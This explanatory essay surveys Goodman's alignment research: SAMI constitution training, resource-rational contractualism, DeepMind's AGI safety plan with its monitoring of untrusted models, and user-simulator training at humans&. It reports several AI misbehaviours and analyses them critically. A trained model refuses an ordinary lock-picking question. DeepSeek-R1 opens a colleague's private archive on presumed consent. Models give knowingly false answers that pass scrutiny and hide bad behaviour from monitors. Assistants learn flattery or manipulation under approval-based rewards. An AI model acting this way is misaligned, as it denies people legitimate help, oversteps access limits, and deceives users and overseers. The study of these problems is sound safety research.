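Fränken and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B to answer requests from an Anthropic dialogue dataset. Claude Opus, a stronger model from Anthropic, wrote the principles, and the researchers shortened them by hand. They tested the trained model on 250 requests for help and 250 potentially harmful ones. GPT-4 judged which of two responses better followed the principles of helpfulness and harmlessness. A second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with principles that summaries should be concise and comprehensive.

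The table gives the SAMI-trained model's win rates (the share of comparisons it won) after three rounds. The last column compares that model with Mistral-7B-instruct, a version of Mistral-7B with standard training in following instructions.

| Task and trained model | Principle writer | Against its own base model | Against Mistral-7B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful requests, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
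| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries, Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries, Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The gains over the base models are too large to be luck, and they took very little training. The final round used 768 examples and six weight updates. The comparison with instruction tuning is much closer. The paper's main text reports win rates of 54% and 57%, although its abstract gives the range as 55% to 57%. With 250 queries, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so 54% is weak evidence of any advantage. Fränken and colleagues concluded that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning, but the dialogue results better support rough parity, and on summaries the trained Mistral-7B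 did slightly worse.

Even parity is notable for a method that uses no human preference labels. But the judge measured only how well a response fitted the constitution, not how useful it was. When someone asked how to pick a lock, the original Mistral-7B began to explain. The trained model declined, recommended a locksmith and said that lock-picking is illegal in most places, which is a poor answer for someone locked out of their own house. Some trained responses also mentioned the constitution itself. The training objective can reward this even if the behaviour is no better, because it makes a response easy to match to its constitution.

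The summary experiment also tested whether a weak model can help align a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than any assistant they trust. Principles written by the small Mistral-7B-instruct worked about as well as those written by Claude Opus, even for training the larger Mixtral-8x7B. But Mixtral was slightly ahead of Mistral-7B-instruct before any SAMI training, so its 65% is not all due to the method. "Be brief" and its opposite are also easy principles for a weak model to write. A harder test would use principles for situations the weak model does not understand.

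A third experiment used Llama-3-70B and twenty principles for summaries, such as writing like a pirate or using emojis. The team trained the model on fifteen of them and held back five, including satirical and philosophical summaries. The trained model beat the base model in 60% of comparisons on the fifteen training principles and 63% on the new ones. When it first wrote out how it would apply the principles, these figures rose to 68% and 67%. It had therefore learned something general about following such instructions, although the team did not compare it with the instruction-tuned version of Llama.

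If SAMI training goes on too long, the model forgets what it knew and produces gibberish, because extreme outputs can keep raising the objective after they stop making sense. The team prevented this by making only a few updates. The method also encourages long responses, which GPT-4 tends to pick over shorter ones. For dialogue, the researchers therefore averaged two win rates, one for responses longer than the base model's and one for the rest.

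More seriously, the same training can teach a model to follow harmful principles, as Fränken and colleagues warned. Two of the four dialogue constitutions required the model to answer every request directly and disregard ethics and the law. The researchers kept the dialogue responses out of their public files to prevent misuse. They still expected the ability to follow principles to do more good than harm, because a developer could use it to make a model harder to misuse. Whether it does depends on who writes the constitution and whether a user can replace it. SAMI trains a model to follow its constitution more closely but doesn't determine which constitution the model should have.

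### What should a model do when people disagree?

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) address that choice in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. The published version has twelve authors, led by the psychologist Sydney Levine, and gives Goodman's affiliation as Google DeepMind. They start from contractualism, the view that the right action is one that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Its appeal for AI is that no group imposes its values on the rest. But real negotiation is slow, and an AI system cannot consult everyone affected before every decision.

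They therefore propose that a system should approximate the agreement and put in effort only where it is worthwhile. Having people negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly, takes the most effort. Having the system simulate the negotiation takes less, and applying a rule, which they treat as the stored result of earlier agreements, takes the least. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone within earshot of a New Year's party has been invited and is happy for it to continue. A system that treats the ban as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement could recognize an exception.

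To make this precise, Levine and colleagues measure the value of an arrangement *x* by its Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) · Δ*u*₂(*x*) · … · Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Each Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains compared with having no agreement. Multiplying favours arrangements that benefit everyone. Gains of 2 and 2 give a product of 4, while gains of 5 and 0.5 give only 2.5 despite a larger total. The system then chooses the decision method *m* with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost *C* of using it:

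max over *m* of E[ Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) · … · Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

Suppose a rule would give two people gains of 2 each. The product of their gains is 4, and subtracting 0.5 for the resources the rule uses leaves a net value of 3.5. Simulated bargaining would find an arrangement with gains of 2 and 3, for a product of 6. Subtracting 1.5 for the resources it uses leaves 4.5, so bargaining is better. If bargaining used 3 instead of 1.5, its net value would fall to 3 and the rule would be better.

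This formula is flawed because its answer depends on the units used to measure gains. If we double the scale for one person's gains, the products become 8 and 12, and bargaining at a cost of 3 now wins by 9 to 7.5, although the gains themselves haven't changed. Without the subtracted cost, the Nash product ranks arrangements the same way on any scale. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several possible versions and leave the measurement of costs to later work.

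They tested the idea on DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The test had 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person it protects. They prompted the models to answer only yes or no, follow rules, simulate a bargain, or choose between rules and bargaining based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

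All four prompts gave nearly perfect accuracy on the easy cases. On the hard ones, rule-following did badly, while simulated bargaining was nearly perfect but used the most text. Models that could choose a method tended to use rules for easy cases and bargaining more often for hard ones, which saved effort but slightly reduced accuracy. The bare yes-or-no prompt used the least text and was still reasonably accurate. Choosing a method helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

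In one hard case, an agent needs a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who cannot be reached. Without the email, the team may lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. DeepSeek-R1 refused to open the archive when it followed rules, but agreed when it simulated a bargain, because it judged that Chloe would consent. The researchers had marked opening the archive as the correct answer.

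The high accuracy shows only that the models can apply the standard they were given. The researchers had marked as correct whatever produced mutual benefit, and the bargaining prompt told the models to seek exactly that and ignore other ideas about morality. The experiment therefore cannot show that opening Chloe's archive is right. In every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule, so the test could not detect a model that broke rules too readily in unusual, high-stakes situations. The agent also has to guess what an absent person would accept, when a yes would help it with its own task. Evans and colleagues had shown that such guesses easily go wrong even with a record of someone's choices.

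Another objection to mutual benefit as the goal is that a bargain can also preserve unfair starting positions. Suppose two people can share 10 units of benefit if they cooperate, but without a deal one would have 6 and the other nothing. The Nash product is then highest when they split the 10 units 8 to 2. The better-off person would refuse an equal split because it would leave them with less than they could get alone. Gabriel and Franklin, who helped write the paper, have since moved away from pure bargaining. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, they suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation.

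Levine and colleagues answer that much of their approach does not depend on mutual benefit. A system could instead approximate principles that nobody could reasonably reject, a standard associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, or even a utilitarian goal of maximizing everyone's well-being. This keeps the idea of matching effort to the stakes, but leaves developers to choose the ideal. In the example above, if each unit did both people the same good, a utilitarian would be indifferent between an 8-2 split and an equal one, while someone who cared about equality would prefer 5 each.

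## What has Goodman said about AI risk, and what has he chosen to work on?

Goodman wrote his alignment papers with other people, so we can't tell from their warnings, such as the one about teaching a model to follow harmful principles, how dangerous he himself expects AI to become. He spoke for himself in a short comment for Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (July 2024).

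The Reuters story was about an unreleased OpenAI project, earlier known as Q*. Reuters had seen an internal document in which OpenAI planned for its models to think ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out long tasks. A person familiar with the project said it resembled STaR. Goodman had no connection with OpenAI and did not know the project, but Reuters paraphrased him as saying that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence. It quoted him calling the prospect "both exciting and terrifying" and saying that if things kept going that way, "we have some serious things to think about as humans".

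The technical claim follows because STaR filters rationales only by their final answer. Training a model to imitate human rationales aims for human performance, but nothing in STaR's loop limits the reasoning to that level. The qualifier "in theory" matters because STaR works only where a person or program can check the answer. A program can check a computer-readable proof that no person could have written, but not whether a city should build a new hospital.

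Goodman's comment is much less specific about the danger. He did not tell Reuters whether he worried about lost jobs, criminals using AI or people losing control of it, and he gave no probability or date. The quotation shows that in 2024 he took superhuman AI seriously and found it partly frightening, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was or what he thought governments should do.

### Safety work at Google DeepMind and elsewhere

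Goodman began working at Google DeepMind in the same year. According to a profile by LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organization, he is both a Stanford professor and a research scientist at DeepMind, where he focuses on AI safety and post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

Goodman and 29 co-authors wrote DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). They argue that developers should find out which dangerous capabilities a model has and keep people who would misuse them from getting access. They also argue that developers should train the model not to act against their intentions, and monitor and restrict it in case this training fails.

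Goodman is not among the paper's 23 core contributors, so his name on it is weak evidence of which parts he worked on or how strongly he holds each view. The paper does show the kind of safety research his employer was pursuing while he was there.

The plan covers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues think such systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers can quickly add to today's training over methods with stronger guarantees that may come too late. They also see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level. Since people will struggle to check the work of a system more capable than they are, the plan uses AI to help them, an approach known as amplified oversight.

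The plan also depends heavily on the assumption that capabilities will not jump suddenly when developers add a little more computing power or research effort. If that is true, developers can test each safety method on the next, slightly stronger model and fix what breaks. Shah and colleagues accept that a single leap from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity would very probably bring some major problem they had not foreseen. Progress could still be fast under their assumption. If AI takes over AI research, the steps could stay small while the time between them shrinks, and developers might have a few weeks to learn from a failure where they once had a year. To keep up, the plan is to hand some of the safety work to AI as well, which makes good checking even more important.

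Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In their example, an AI gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. Training can encourage this if it rewards any answer that passes a weak check. Their second line of defence is therefore to limit the model's access and monitor it closely, as a company might do with an employee it does not fully trust. But they caution against training the model on the monitor's verdicts, since the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

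Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory, and parts of it do not work yet. Researchers have not found a reliable way to delete a dangerous capability from a model without risking useful ones. Testers can measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, but they cannot yet use that to estimate the overall risk.

The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI lists Goodman as a contributor, with his posts at Stanford University and Google DeepMind. The conference's report, the Singapore Consensus, recommends research on assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of them once they are in use. It does not propose a law or a halt to development.

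Goodman is also connected to LawZero itself, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero's *Team* page lists him by his Stanford title alongside several outside researchers, including the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and the heads of METR and Transluce, which both evaluate AI models. LawZero doesn't state his role there or in his profile, so it is unclear whether he advises the organization, does research for it or has some looser tie.

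### humans&

Goodman then co-founded humans&, a California start-up, with Eric Zelikman (STaR's first author), Georges Harik and others. Harik, an early Google employee, had written Quiet-STaR with Zelikman and Goodman. The company was three months old in January 2026 and had about 20 AI specialists, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026).

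By then Humans& had raised $480 million in its first large funding round. Investors valued it at $4.48 billion, according to the company and Reuters' *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026). Harik and the investment firm SV Angel led the round, and Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, also took part. In March the company's law firm, Goodwin (2026), put the total at over $500 million. The company had no product when it announced the round, so these sums reflect what investors hoped for from the founders.

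humans& wants to train models that are better at collaborating with people. It plans for them to handle tasks that take hours, work with other AI systems and ask workers for information they need, SiliconANGLE reported. Goodman had worked on the last of these before, in STaR-GATE.

The company also planned to use reinforcement learning, which raises a problem that STaR did not have. There is no answer key for a week of helping someone plan a project, as there is for a maths problem. The person could judge the help at the end, but reinforcement learning may need many thousands of attempts, and few people would tolerate that many bad ones.

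### Training against simulated people

One solution is a user simulator, a model trained to behave like a person. The simulator opens a conversation with some goal, the assistant replies, and the two continue until the task ends. The assistant is then rewarded according to how well the conversation went. humans& trains Ampersand, its October 2026 model, in long simulations of this kind with a user simulator called Persimmon. Whether success in these simulations carries over to real users depends on how closely Persimmon resembles them.

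If simulated users don't resemble real ones, an assistant trained with them can learn the wrong habit. Suppose that some users forget to mention a deadline, and that the assistant's work is always useful when it knows the deadline but useful only half the time when it doesn't. Useful work scores 1, and asking a user about deadlines subtracts 0.1 for the interruption. If simulated users forget the deadline in 10% of conversations, asking every user gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on average, which is less than the 0.1 subtracted, so the assistant learns not to ask. If real users forget it 60% of the time, asking would gain 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the assistant should ask, but its scores in the simulation would not show this.

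Simulated users can easily be too helpful in this way. The simplest way to make one is to tell an ordinary assistant model to play a user, but that model has been trained to be clear and cooperative. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared this role-play with a model trained specifically to write the user's side of a conversation. Both simulators brought coding and maths problems to the same assistant, GPT-4o. The role-played user made simple, direct requests. The assistant's performance fell from 74.6% with that user to 57.4% with the specially trained one.

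The assistant was the same in both cases, so the 17-point difference came from the simulated user. A simulated user that wrote nonsense would also lower the score, so the researchers checked how realistic the simulators were by comparing them with human behaviour. The specially trained models matched it better, which makes it likely that tests with role-played users overstate how well an assistant will cope with real ones.

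Even a simulator that closely matches recorded conversations may fail in new ones. This is a serious problem for training, because an assistant in training keeps trying things that no recorded user has faced. Google Research's *ConvApparel* tests for this using people's conversations with a good shopping assistant and a bad one. The researchers train a simulator only on the conversations with the good assistant, then have it talk to the bad one. Real people became more frustrated and less satisfied with the bad assistant. If the simulated customer stays cheerful, it has learned to write like a satisfied customer without learning what satisfies people.

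An assistant trained against that cheerful customer would get no signal that it had become annoying. Even a simulator that passes the test can react correctly to bad shopping advice but wrongly predict how someone takes criticism of their work. The most direct check is to train several assistants that differ only in their simulator and let people use each one. This measures what the developer cares about, but it brings back the slow human testing that simulators were meant to reduce.

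### Does modelling people make AI safer?

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argued that a system must understand people's mistakes to learn what they value. A good simulator of people would contain much of that understanding. An assistant could practice on simulated people who change their minds, leave things out or ask for something they will regret, so its early mistakes wouldn't hurt anyone. humans& is relying on a version of this idea in trying to make models better at working with people.

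Long simulations could strengthen the case. A reward given at the end of a single chat favours advice that sounds good at the time, but if the simulation covers weeks, the reward can depend on how the advice turned out. Someone who asks for help writing an angry resignation letter might rate a quick draft highly today and wish next month that the assistant had suggested waiting a day. A longer simulation only helps if it predicts that regret correctly, and there is far less data on how people's decisions turn out than on how they write messages.

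The main danger is that an assistant trained to get a good response from people may learn to manipulate them. This is close to ordinary communication as the RSA model describes it, in which a speaker chooses words by what the listener will conclude from them. If the speaker's goal is to please the listener or sell them something, rather than help them reach the right conclusion, the same calculation produces flattery or a sales pitch, and a better model of the listener makes both more effective.

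Shah and colleagues warn of the general form of this problem, in which false answers satisfy human overseers. A simulated user whose approval serves as the reward is also a kind of overseer, though they were not writing about user simulators. Suppose honest advice gets average approval of 0.7 and flattery gets 0.8. Training will favour flattery, and making the simulator more realistic will not help if real people like flattery too. The developer has to reward something other than approval, such as whether the person's plan worked or whether they ended up with accurate beliefs.

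A realistic simulator also carries a risk, because a model that writes convincingly as a person can help someone impersonate one. Shah and colleagues would class this as misuse, and two of their remedies fit it well, restricting who can use the model and protecting its weights from theft. A company needs its simulator only for training and testing, so it can keep the model private, but that doesn't protect anyone if another developer publishes a similar one.

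Manipulation is harder to contain because people use the same assistant that may have learned it. Its severity depends heavily on what the assistant's training rewards, and a high score from simulated users cannot rule it out. A tester would have to check for manipulation separately, for example by asking users whether they still agree with the assistant's advice some weeks later.
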